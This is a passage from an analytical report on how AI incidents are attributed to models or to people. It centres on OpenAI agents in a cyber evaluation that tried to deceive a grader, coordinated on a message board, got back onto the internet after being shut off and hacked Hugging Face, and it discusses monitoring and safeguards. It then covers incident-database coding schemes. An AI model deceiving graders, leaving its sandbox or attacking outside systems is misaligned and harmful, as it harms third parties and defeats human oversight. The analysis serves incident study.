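METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, where they worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had a task that was impossible because of an unintended fault in the test. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside the scope of their task.

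This is the best evidence available about the models, but it has limits, which Wijk and colleagues describe. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they lost nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They used AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. They also say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

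The investigation's scope matters more to the dispute over cause. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to July 13. The researchers say the agreed period began on June 26, although nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. So the June 27 alert fell within the agreed dates, but the staff's response to it was outside the agreed subject. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation.

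Wijk and colleagues could therefore establish a good deal about what the models did, but very little about whether managers should have prevented it. Their report does not show that the models were the main cause, because nobody asked them to compare the models' contribution with anyone else's. Nguyen and colleagues' point is well supported here, because an inquiry that studies only model behaviour will find causes only in that behaviour, and readers may mistake this limit in scope for a finding about what caused the incident.

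### Whether the models did as they were told

The case for calling the Hugging Face hack a human failure would be much stronger if the models had only followed instructions. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, took the view that they had in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told the magazine that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. He said hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

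Evidence published after that article favours Hobbhahn. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Most of the agents involved had worked out the code by a shortcut. In their reasoning, they assumed that the automatic grader would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI says its grader made no such check, and the agents gained nothing from the extra effort.

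*The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues that an agent that took its instructions too literally would have had little reason to continue after finding the code. It links the behaviour to experiments on reward-seeking but concedes that they do not prove what caused this incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the event a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in unintended ways. That describes the behaviour well enough but doesn't explain why it reached a real company.

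### Applying the but-for test to both sides

The AI Incident Database applies its but-for test to a whole AI system, but the test also works for a particular trait of a model or a decision by its developers.

The model's behaviour passes the but-for test, because the intrusion probably would not have happened if OpenAI had kept every gap in its procedures but tested a model that stopped when a task proved impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Some agents found the board, described what was happening there as unethical, and left. Since agents in the same environment behaved differently, the environment alone did not determine the outcome.

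OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked at the time, because OpenAI improved its ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Even so, an alert followed by a halt would very likely have prevented the harm without any change to the models.

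OpenAI's decision to reduce safeguards also contributed to the incident. It deliberately left out protections that it gives to customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that testing with reduced safeguards was "totally normal" and that what had changed was the models' capability, though he also thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

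Critics most often cite the June 27 decision, which is harder to assess. Stopping that run would not have stopped the runs that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI launched those in July. In early July OpenAI took the affected service down, cleared the message board and closed the routes it knew about, but by July 8 agents had set up a new board and reached the internet again. Restarting the June run under similar conditions after a brief halt would probably have led to the same result, though halting it until someone understood what the agents were doing might well have prevented the intrusion. The case against resuming on July 7 is therefore stronger, because OpenAI had more evidence by then. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July alert did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, although other staff had seen such messages in May and June.

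Other people's mistakes also contributed, because the agents used login details that account owners had left exposed on the public internet. CSET researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said "the front door was left open" on some of the affected accounts, as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

These conditions can all pass the test because, when harm requires several things to go wrong together, removing any one of them prevents it. The test therefore cannot show how much each condition contributed, and a database that allows only one main cause will lose part of the explanation whichever cause the editor enters.

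The human and model causes are also connected. OpenAI says the research model behind most of the attack trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced this cheating. If staff had understood the signs in May, they might have changed both what the model learned and the conditions of its later test.

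OpenAI could test part of this through ablation, which means removing part of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. METR has called for root-cause investigations that include ablation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would be an experimental but-for test, but it would be expensive and require access to the training data.

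### Moral crumple zones

The opposite error, blaming a person for a system's behaviour, is common elsewhere. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame for its behaviour, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

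One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had seconds to work out what was happening. They made serious mistakes, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts dwelt on those mistakes and paid less attention to the automation, which had left the pilots out of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency. She developed her idea from a few well-documented accidents, so it describes how blame can shift to people but doesn't measure how often that happens.

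In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's model had been slow to recognise the victim, and the supervisor in the driver's seat had been looking away from the road. Arizona prosecutors charged the supervisor but not the company. A record that lists only "human error" would omit the model's delay and the decision to have one person watch it for hours.

Safety researchers have argued for decades that the label "human error" should begin an inquiry. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding "Human Error"*, tells investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, given what they could see and what the organisation rewarded. Jens Rasmussen pointed out in 1990 that any chain of causes can be traced further back, and that investigators tend to stop at a familiar cause they know how to fix. A careless operator is one such cause, because retraining or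 dismissal is an easy remedy.

Critics of OpenAI can also stop too early, by blaming the on-call staff of June 27 because they were the people closest to the incident. The staff were responding to an alert about a test designed to make models attack software, so aggressive activity would have looked less strange to them than it does now. The advice they gave matters less than whether they had the authority to stop a research run and what consequences they would have faced for being wrong. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that the old ones were unclear.

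Calling a model's behaviour "misaligned" can end an inquiry too early. The term describes a gap between what the model did and what its developers wanted, but does not identify which part of the training produced it.

### The UK English tests

A person's approval can hide how much a model contributed. In 2014 a BBC investigation showed that stand-ins were sitting spoken English tests for visa applicants at some British test centres. The testing company, ETS, used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice on recordings made under different names. Trained listeners then reviewed the matches.

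The National Audit Office, which examined the affair in 2019, reported that ETS classed 58 per cent of 58,458 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. A questionable result did not always mean that a voice had matched, because ETS could also doubt a test if the centre had produced many invalid ones. The usual summary is that the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings and reviewers still invalidated more than half, but the 97 per cent figure also includes tests that ETS doubted because of the centre.

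These numbers don't show how often the software was wrong. Cheating was widespread at some centres, so a very high rate could reflect real fraud, an oversensitive system or both. In 2022 an immigration tribunal held that the voice evidence was strong enough to require an answer from the people accused. But by then thousands of people had won appeals, some on unrelated grounds. The audit office also found that the Home Office had lacked the expertise to check the results when it began cancelling visas.

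The reviewers were a safeguard, since they did not confirm every match. But the software had already flagged the recordings they heard, and it is hard to judge two similar voices independently after a machine has proposed that they match. If the software wrongly matched the voices of two different people and the reviewers agreed, the official record would show a human decision. An annotator could file the case under human error and be right about who made the final finding, but the model's mistake would not be counted. Detecting that mistake would require comparing the reviewers' decisions on flagged recordings with their decisions on similar recordings that the software had not flagged.

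### Invented legal citations

Lawyers who cite invented cases have much more control than those reviewers did. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. Courts in many countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

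Both causes again pass the but-for test. If the model had not invented the cases, there would have been nothing false to file, and if the lawyers had spent a few minutes checking a legal database, they would have found that the cases did not exist. It would be a stretch to call the lawyers a moral crumple zone, and courts are right to hold them responsible, because they had the tools, the training and the duty to check.

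However, deciding who was responsible does not establish what failed. A court can decide whether a lawyer broke a professional duty without finding out why a model produced false citations. A researcher who collects court rulings will therefore record these events as human misconduct, while one who collects examples of hallucination, the usual word for a model's confident inventions, will record them as model failures. Neither can measure how reliable models are by counting cases. The count will fall if lawyers begin checking their citations, even if the models produce just as many false ones, and it will rise if more lawyers use the same models with the same care.

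Courts have begun to look beyond the person who signed the document. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London said that guidance to individual lawyers was not enough and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps. This is close to Dekker's advice. A junior lawyer under pressure to file quickly may work at a firm that provides a chatbot but doesn't allow time to check its output.

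### Who gains from each label

Developers have a reason to prefer the word "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that attributing autonomy to the models excuses the company and makes its products look extremely powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* rejects some people's further claim that the whole incident was a marketing stunt, pointing out that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and drew in law enforcement. Khlaaf's argument does not depend on the incident being staged, because a company can choose the most flattering description of a real and embarrassing failure.

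Calling a model "misaligned" can reflect badly on its developer, because it implies that the next model might do the same. In August OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, was still on hold. A developer can be more comfortable admitting gaps in human procedure, which are easier to fix than a model's learned behaviour. When OpenAI says that its ordinary customer protections could have made the models far less dangerous, it accepts blame for leaving those protections out but also vouches for the product it sells.

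Organisations that deploy someone else's system can blame a failure on either the system or a person. Stanford's hospital leaders blamed their vaccine formula. An agency that has someone review the software's output can instead say that a trained person made the decision. That claim protects the software's reputation even if the agency gives the reviewer no time to disagree with the software.

A label that names a company and a duty is usually the most useful to people who suffer harm, because a model can't pay damages. But victims also have reputations to protect. A hacked company looks less careless if the intruder was unprecedented. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also used the incident to argue for developing AI openly, which is his company's business. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, praised both companies' responses but warned that the public was hearing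 two narratives, each convenient for its author.

Critics also have an interest in how incidents are classified. Lawyers and former regulators who want to hold companies to account benefit from the label "human decisions", because existing law already covers negligence and they need not explain a neural network to a judge. Researchers who have long predicted that models would pursue success in harmful ways gain an example when an incident is labelled "misaligned". Opponents of new AI laws can use "human error" to argue that nothing about the technology needs regulating, while Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, worries that self-serving hype about rogue AI will steer regulators towards the wrong fixes.

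These interests are a reason to give more weight to what people say against their own interest, though they don't make any label false. OpenAI's admission that its staff saw the warning signs is good evidence because it exposes the company to lawsuits. Its estimate that its current monitor would have caught the attack needs an outside check. Hobbhahn's business depends on concern about misaligned models, yet he told Scientific American that a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

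## What researchers found when they recoded the incident databases

Researchers with no stake in an incident can recode it, which means rereading the records and sorting the incident into their own categories. Several groups have done this with the AI Incident Database (AIID) since 2021. None has published a database-wide count of how many incidents came from fixed rules and how many from learned behaviour. Two of the classification schemes include a field that could have produced this count, but both fields require technical details that news reports rarely contain.

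### CSET's two rounds of annotation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, began classifying incidents in 2021, starting with 100. Annotators assigned each incident one or more of three types of failure. "Specification" meant that the system did not do what its designer or operator really wanted. "Robustness" meant that it acted unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs, and "assurance" meant that nobody could adequately monitor or control it. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 45 incidents under specification, 35 under robustness, 16 under assurance and 22 as unclear.

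Written formulas and trained models can both fail in all three ways. The software that miscoded cerebral palsy in Arkansas had a specification failure, because it didn't do what its designers wanted. MCAS, which pushed two airliners' noses down because of false sensor readings, would be a robustness failure. AI safety researchers often use "specification" more narrowly, for a trained model that pursues the wrong objective, so a reader could easily mistake the 45 for evidence of that problem.

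Annotators also tagged, in their own words, the techniques each system used. The most common tag, "machine learning", appeared on only 19 of the 100 incidents. Some of the other 81 may also have involved machine learning rather than written rules, because some annotators used more specific tags such as "facial recognition" or "natural language processing".

CSET's second, more ambitious edition covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 before CSET discontinued the work, according to the since-updated notes to its annotation files (CSET, 2023). *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications in 2024, and neither source explains the difference. Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed their answers, and CSET checked a random selection before publication.

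One question was whether the incident involved an AI system. Annotators could answer "yes", "no", or "maybe" if the system might only have been an expert rules system. CSET's two reports do not give the totals, but even those would not show how many incidents involved fixed rules. A "no" could mean a formula like the kidney equation or a machine that calculated nothing, and a "maybe" depends on what the annotator could find out.

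A second field, in which annotators described the system's tools and methods in their own words, comes closer. The AI Incident Database instructions list "rules" as a possible entry, alongside "neural networks", "decision trees" and others. According to the instructions, annotators will probably lack the information to fill in the field and should then write "unclear". Anyone counting fixed-rule systems in CSET's data could start with this field, but would have to decide how to treat the unclear cases.

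CSET's reports give no figure for how often the two annotators agreed. The AI Incident Database stores individual annotators' answers in separate sets, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so a researcher could calculate it, but nobody appears to have published the result.

CSET's staff have described the disagreements in general terms. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their examples, a Scottish football club installed an AI camera to follow the ball. During a match in October 2020, the camera kept following a referee's bald head, and the broadcast missed much of the game. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. *Lessons for Editors* adds that extra questions about the setting of each incident reduced but did not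 eliminate the variation between annotators, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

These disagreements are about harm. Even annotators who agree that someone died may not know whether a formula or a model was responsible.

### Why the sector table is not a count of non-AI cases

CSET's most accessible result is a table of the economic sectors in which incidents occurred. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives one set of figures for all annotated incidents and another for those that met CSET's definition of AI harm. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

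| Sector | Tags on all annotated incidents | Tags on incidents that met CSET's definition | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
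| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Administrative and support services | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| All others, including unclear | 33 | 19 | 58% |
| Total | 268 | 174 | 65% |

Recoding removed nine of the 15 education tags. The table does not show that most "AI incidents" in schools involved ordinary software, because failing any part of CSET's definition was enough to exclude an incident. The definition required that an identifiable person, group or thing experienced harm or a real risk of it, and that the harm followed directly from the behaviour of an AI system.

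The table does not separate the different reasons for excluding an incident. The football camera certainly used AI, but it could be excluded because nobody suffered a recognised harm. The Delhi metro train is excluded because its AI did not cause the crash. Only an incident like the kidney equation is excluded because there was no AI system.

The 94 lost tags also represent fewer than 94 incidents, because one incident can have several tags. If the 268 tags belong to the 214 incidents that the database's editors counted, each incident had about 1.25 tags on average. An incident involving a camera system used by police in a school, for example, might be tagged under both education and law enforcement, and it would lose both tags if it didn't meet the definition. The numbers for individual sectors are also small, so changing the judgement about one school would move education's share by almost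 seven percentage points.

Another table on the same page offers rough evidence that incidents in which a system treated groups differently were more likely than incidents overall to meet the definition. When annotators found such treatment, they recorded its basis, such as race or sex. Race appears 43 times among all annotated incidents and 37 times among those that met the definition. Sex falls from 21 to 18, disability from 11 to 10, and religion stays at 11. Across all the named bases, 83 per cent of the tags remain (114 of 137), compared with 65 per cent of the sector tags.

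Most incidents in this second table already met the requirement for harm, since someone had been treated unequally. They dropped out less often, which suggests that missing or doubtful harm explains a good part of the losses in the sector table. The same reasoning may explain why law enforcement lost so little. According to Hoffmann, by 2025 the AIID held at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. In such cases the harm, the victim and the AI system are all fairly easy to identify. These are inferences from overlapping tags, so they can't show what percentage of the losses each reason explains.

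The education incidents may still include more than their share of systems that follow fixed rules. When Ireland cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020, officials used a statistical formula to adjust the marks that teachers had estimated. Hoffmann and Frase list "flawed student evaluations" among the harms that AI has been implicated in, and cite an article about the Irish grades. Later in the same report, they define AI in a way that excludes statistical algorithms. Other users of the database will probably include such cases more often, since even Hoffmann and Frase, who wrote the definition, included one in passing.

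Hoffmann acknowledges that CSET did not choose these incidents at random, so the proportions among those it annotated may not hold for the rest of the database.

### Known and potential causes

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which is meant for inferring technical causes from public reports that seldom state them. An annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certainly right or "potential" if it is probably right, and attaches the supporting text.

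Their worked example is an incident in which Facebook's software mistranslated a post. The annotator first records the system's goal, translation, which is obvious from the news reports. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving translation to see which techniques those systems used. From those records and some general knowledge of how translation software works, the annotator infers which techniques Facebook probably used. Finally, the annotator uses the goal, the techniques and the earlier records to infer likely technical failures.

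Pittaras and McGregor had annotators with PhD-level expertise in machine learning or AI safety label 41 incidents. The annotators classed about 49 per cent of the labels as known and 51 per cent as potential. On average, they gave each incident 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for techniques and 3.78 for causes of failure. Pittaras and McGregor say that a system's goal is nearly always known and its techniques are often knowable, while the causes of failure depend on expert analysis. The annotators therefore applied the most labels where the reports contained the least information. That may be reasonable, since an accident can have many causes, but a large number of cause labels doesn't show that the evidence about causes is good.

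Annotators who borrow from earlier incidents also risk repeating earlier guesses. Suppose a welfare agency cuts payments with software that it refuses to describe. An annotator looks up other incidents involving welfare decisions and finds that most list a trained classifier, though some of those entries may be informed guesses. The annotator adds "classifier" as a potential technique, and the next annotator finds one more precedent for it. A formula like the one in Arkansas could have received the same label before the lawsuits made its workings public. The word "potential" marks the label as uncertain, but that distinction is lost when someone adds the known and potential labels together.

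By 2024 the taxonomy covered 188 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five most common labels in each field, and "conditional logic", meaning if-then instructions, appears as a potential technology in 20 incidents. This is the closest any of the recoding work comes to counting fixed rules. "Conditional logic" is not among the five most common known technologies, the fifth of which has 26 incidents, so it is a known technology in at most 26.

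Even these figures describe what a system contained rather than what went wrong. A self-driving car may use a neural network to recognise a pedestrian and an if-then rule to apply the brakes. If the network misses the pedestrian, the label "conditional logic" is still correct for the car, even though the rule worked as written.

The labels for causes are also slanted, toward machine learning. The most common known cause, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", which usually means that a model performed badly on inputs unlike those it had trained on. "Distributional bias" appears in 39, and the most common potential causes include "limited dataset" and "underfitting". These terms describe problems with learning from data, though other common labels, such as "lack of transparency", could also apply to a secret formula that involves no learning. Annotators may add new labels, so they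 could write "wrong rule", but people trained in machine learning who work from a list of its problems are likely to find problems of that kind.

*Lessons for Editors* reports that the taxonomy is also hard to apply to incidents in which nothing technical failed. For example, when someone makes a convincing fake video of a politician, the software has worked as intended. The editors suggest not applying the taxonomy to such cases. That is sensible, but it means researchers cannot treat the 188 incidents as a cross-section of the database.

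### CSET's random sample of 200

Hoffmann's 2025 report avoids one weakness of the earlier CSET work by using a random sample. Hoffmann first read more than 200 annotated incidents and drew six "mechanisms" of harm from them. A system can be harmful by design, users can misuse it, or attackers can interfere with it. The other three are unintentional: the AI fails, the people overseeing it fail, or a system that works properly does damage because of where it is deployed. In one example of the last, a Starbucks scheduling program matched staff to predicted customer numbers and left employees with unpredictable hours.

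To check whether the six categories still suited newer incidents, Hoffmann then applied them to 200 randomly chosen records from the AIID. AI failure was the largest category, with 89 incidents, or 44.5 per cent. The margin of sampling error is about seven percentage points either way. That doesn't include coding mistakes, and Hoffmann reports neither a second coder nor a measure of agreement for this sample.

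The category includes faulty behaviour whether people programmed it or a model learned it. Hoffmann concludes from the 89 incidents that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it "cannot (yet) reliably perform". That is a fair reading when facial recognition identifies the wrong man, but it does not follow from a case like Arkansas, where the software reliably applied a miscoded rule.

The categories overlap, so the figures add up to more than 200. For example, Hoffmann mentions crashes involving driver-assistance software under AI failure, because the software contributed to them, and again under failures of human oversight, because drivers stopped paying attention. In many of the crashes that US regulators investigated, the software handed control back less than a second before impact. Recording both causes is more accurate than choosing one, but it means that subtracting the 89 from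 200 does not give the number of incidents caused by human error.

In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or used one designed to do harm. For instance, a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl might come from a general-purpose image generator or from an app built to undress people in photographs. The harm to the victim is the same, but the developer of the image generator needs better safeguards, while the developer of the app built it to do harm. Outsiders usually can't see which model produced the image, so almost a quarter of the sample remained undecided.

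Hoffmann shows these 48 cases separately, so readers can see how much doubt there was about intent. The report has no similar category for incidents in which it was unclear whether the AI or another part of the system had failed, so readers cannot tell how many there were.

### The study of 874 incidents

In the largest study with human coders, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues set out to learn whether programmers who build software on top of existing AI models worry about the right things. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 others, and compared the developers' concerns with all 874 incidents in the AIID as of January 13, 2025.

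The interviews supplied the categories. Two of the researchers read each incident and assigned it to one or more of eight concerns. Their results were:

| Concern | Incidents | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness of the model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
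| Data used to adapt the model to a task | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Data used to train the original model | 4 | 0.5% |

The 874 incidents received 1,350 labels between them, or about one and a half each.

This is the only one of the human recoding studies here that reports how well its coders agreed. After two practice rounds of 50 incidents each, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

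kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two coders would have agreed on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 86 per cent. Researchers generally regard that level of agreement as good. The coders then worked through the remaining incidents separately, 100 at a time, and settled their disagreements as they went.

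Gao and colleagues report a single kappa for all eight categories rather than one for each. Coders might agree almost every time about malicious use, which news reports tend to describe clearly, and much less often about whether a bad result came from an unreliable model or a careless user. The usual form of kappa also assumes one label per item, and the researchers allowed several without saying how they adjusted the calculation.

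Agreement between coders does not show that they identified the right cause, because both read the same press reports. If an article blames "the algorithm" for cuts to home care, two careful readers will probably both choose "reliability and robustness of the model", even if the system contained no trained model.

None of the eight categories is meant for written rules. Gao and colleagues define an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by "an AI component", and they describe all 874 records as AI failures. But the AIID's editors include an incident when an AI system was implicated, even if it worked as intended. The study's own results include 242 incidents in which people used software maliciously, often with complete success.

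This affects the study's main comparison. The developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed reuse trained models from sites such as Hugging Face. Misuse appears often in the AIID but seldom came up in the interviews, so the researchers argue that these developers pay too little attention to it. They may be right, but some of the incidents involve systems unlike anything the developers build, and the comparison would be stronger without those incidents.

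In a side table, Gao and colleagues recorded that 43.0 per cent of incidents involved computer vision and 38.1 per cent involved language processing. At least 18.9 per cent, or about 165 incidents, therefore involved neither or were not described clearly enough to tell. This group probably includes many fixed rules, along with recommendation systems, credit models and other programs that learn from tables of data. It would be a good place to look for fixed rules, but its size is not an estimate of how many there are, because a vision or language system can also fail through a written rule.

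### A language model as the coder

The main argument for automating classification is that people can't keep up with a database that grows by hundreds of incidents a year. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that gives the reports on each incident to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The results appear on the AI Incident Tracker, a website of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

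As Mylius described it in April 2025, the tool used the model twice for each incident. First, the model read the reports, summarised the event, listed the harms and assigned categories of risk and cause. Then it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured list. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification and a confidence rating for every decision, so a person could trace a mistake.

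The separation protected the severity ratings from journalists' opinions, but the model still assigned the cause in the first step, using the full articles. An article that repeatedly calls a benefits formula "AI" could therefore influence the cause label directly.

The categories for cause come from another MIT project, the AI Risk Repository. They cover who or what was responsible (a human, an AI or something else), whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. These categories don't clearly fit a fixed rule. The model could defensibly label the cause "human" because a person wrote the rule, or "AI" because a computer applied it. The repository's automated labels put the two AIID records of the Arkansas formula in different categories.

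Spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents, and by much more for a few. Mylius called the tool a proof of concept and advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

MIT now makes a stronger claim on its website, that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. An earlier version of the page used the same words. MIT describes an article on the subject as forthcoming, but without it, readers can't tell how high that standard is. Matching the experts would be impressive if they agree with each other on nine incidents out of ten, but not if they agree on six. The claim also lumps together the many kinds of judgement the classifier makes, and it could match experts on whether someone died without matching them on who or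 what caused the death.

The comparison with experts has the same limit as the kappa in the study of 874 incidents. Because the experts read only the press reports, the comparison can show whether the model interprets the reports as a person would, but not whether the reports describe the mechanism correctly.

The tracker is most useful for questions that the reports answer, such as whether an incident was intentional. A reporter usually knows when someone has made a fake video to steal money. MIT reports that the classifier marked about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as occurring before deployment, and that making deepfake videos was the most common purpose of the systems involved. Since so many incidents involve systems that did what their users wanted, the total number of incidents is not a count of malfunctioning models. MIT also lists possible causes "identified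 by the model" for each incident. These need more caution, because language models are good at suggesting plausible technical explanations, even for systems that nobody has described.

### Where a faulty written rule ends up

The table shows how the Arkansas formula, or another like it, would most likely be classified under each of these schemes, judging by their definitions.

| Scheme | Incidents covered | Published agreement | Likely label for a faulty written rule |
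|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | 100 | None | Specification or robustness |
| CSET, second edition | 214 with published classifications | None | "No" or "maybe" for AI; possibly "rules" under methods |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | 188 | None | "Conditional logic" as a technology, with no standard label for the cause |
| Hoffmann's random sample | 200 | None | AI failure |
| Gao and colleagues | 874 | Kappa of 0.71 in early rounds | Reliability and robustness of the model |
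| MIT's tracker | Whole database | "Comparable" to two experts, with no figure | "AI" or "human" |

Only two schemes can record the distinction, and each covers about 200 incidents. The schemes that cover the most incidents have no way to record it. Only the second edition of CSET's scheme defines AI in a way that would exclude the formula, and CSET's 2025 report did not keep that distinction between AI and the formula.

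The recoding is still useful. Journalists usually report what a system was for, who suffered, how badly, and whether somebody meant it to happen, and annotators can code these details fairly consistently. A regulator who wants to know which sectors produce the most complaints doesn't need much more. Recoding can also correct obvious mistakes, such as treating a deliberate fraud as a malfunction.

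Recoding an article can't recover facts its author never learned. Atherton and McGregor state that the AIID records allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim, so a recoder often starts from one side's account. *Lessons for Editors* argues that some facts will remain unknown even if the law requires companies to report incidents. Developers may have changed the model since the incident, logs may be incomplete or destroyed, and what would have happened without the AI is hypothetical. The paper's answer is to record the uncertainty and keep investigating, as aviation and cybersecurity investigators do.

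Coders can produce a usable result even if they record some cases as undecided. Suppose they reread Hoffmann's 89 AI failures, asking only whether the behaviour that failed was written or learned, and found 10 clear cases of written rules, 45 clear cases of trained models and 34 cases they could not decide. The share of written rules would then be between 11 per cent (10 of 89) and 49 per cent (44 of 89). That range is wide, but it would be more informative than anything now available.

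Leaving out the undecided cases would give 10 out of 55, or 18 per cent, but that figure is only right if the undecided incidents resemble the others. They probably don't, because companies' private models are harder to examine than public agencies' formulas. Trained models may therefore be more common among the undecided cases, which would make 18 per cent too high.

Researchers could also test the accuracy of this kind of coding by choosing incidents whose mechanisms later became public through lawsuits or investigations, giving coders only the news reports from the first few weeks, and comparing their answers with the mechanisms later revealed. This would show how often people, or a language model, mistake a written rule for a trained one. None of the studies here reports such a test, and agreement between coders cannot replace it.

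## How news coverage becomes incident data

Even if a reporter gets the cause of an event right, the cause can be left out later, when an editor writes the incident record or a statistician counts the year's incidents. The case of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in March 2016, went through all three stages.

### From a chatbot's posts to an annual total

Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after releasing it. Many of the bot's offensive posts were sentences that users had sent it after the words "repeat after me", and it composed others itself. The usual headline was that Twitter users had taught Tay to be racist, which would make the posts learned behaviour, but repeating a sentence doesn't require learning from it. Nobody has published how many posts came from each source, and it never became public whether engineers had programmed the repeating as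 a fixed rule or the model had picked it up.

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), Tay is Incident 6, "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter". The title applies "allegedly" to the posts, which Microsoft admitted, and leaves out the cause, which is in doubt. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to state admitted events directly and keep cautious wording for contested causes.

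The next stage is classification. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) used Tay as an example of a security incident, in which the AI system is the target. That label fits the trick of getting Tay to repeat users' words, which exploited a weakness. It fits less well with the common use of Tay as evidence that models absorb bad values from the people they talk to. A chart of incidents per year shows neither reading, because Tay only adds one to the total for 2016.

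### Which events get in, and what the articles contain

The fullest study of what the AIID's press reports contain is *From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025). They downloaded the database on March 10, 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed.

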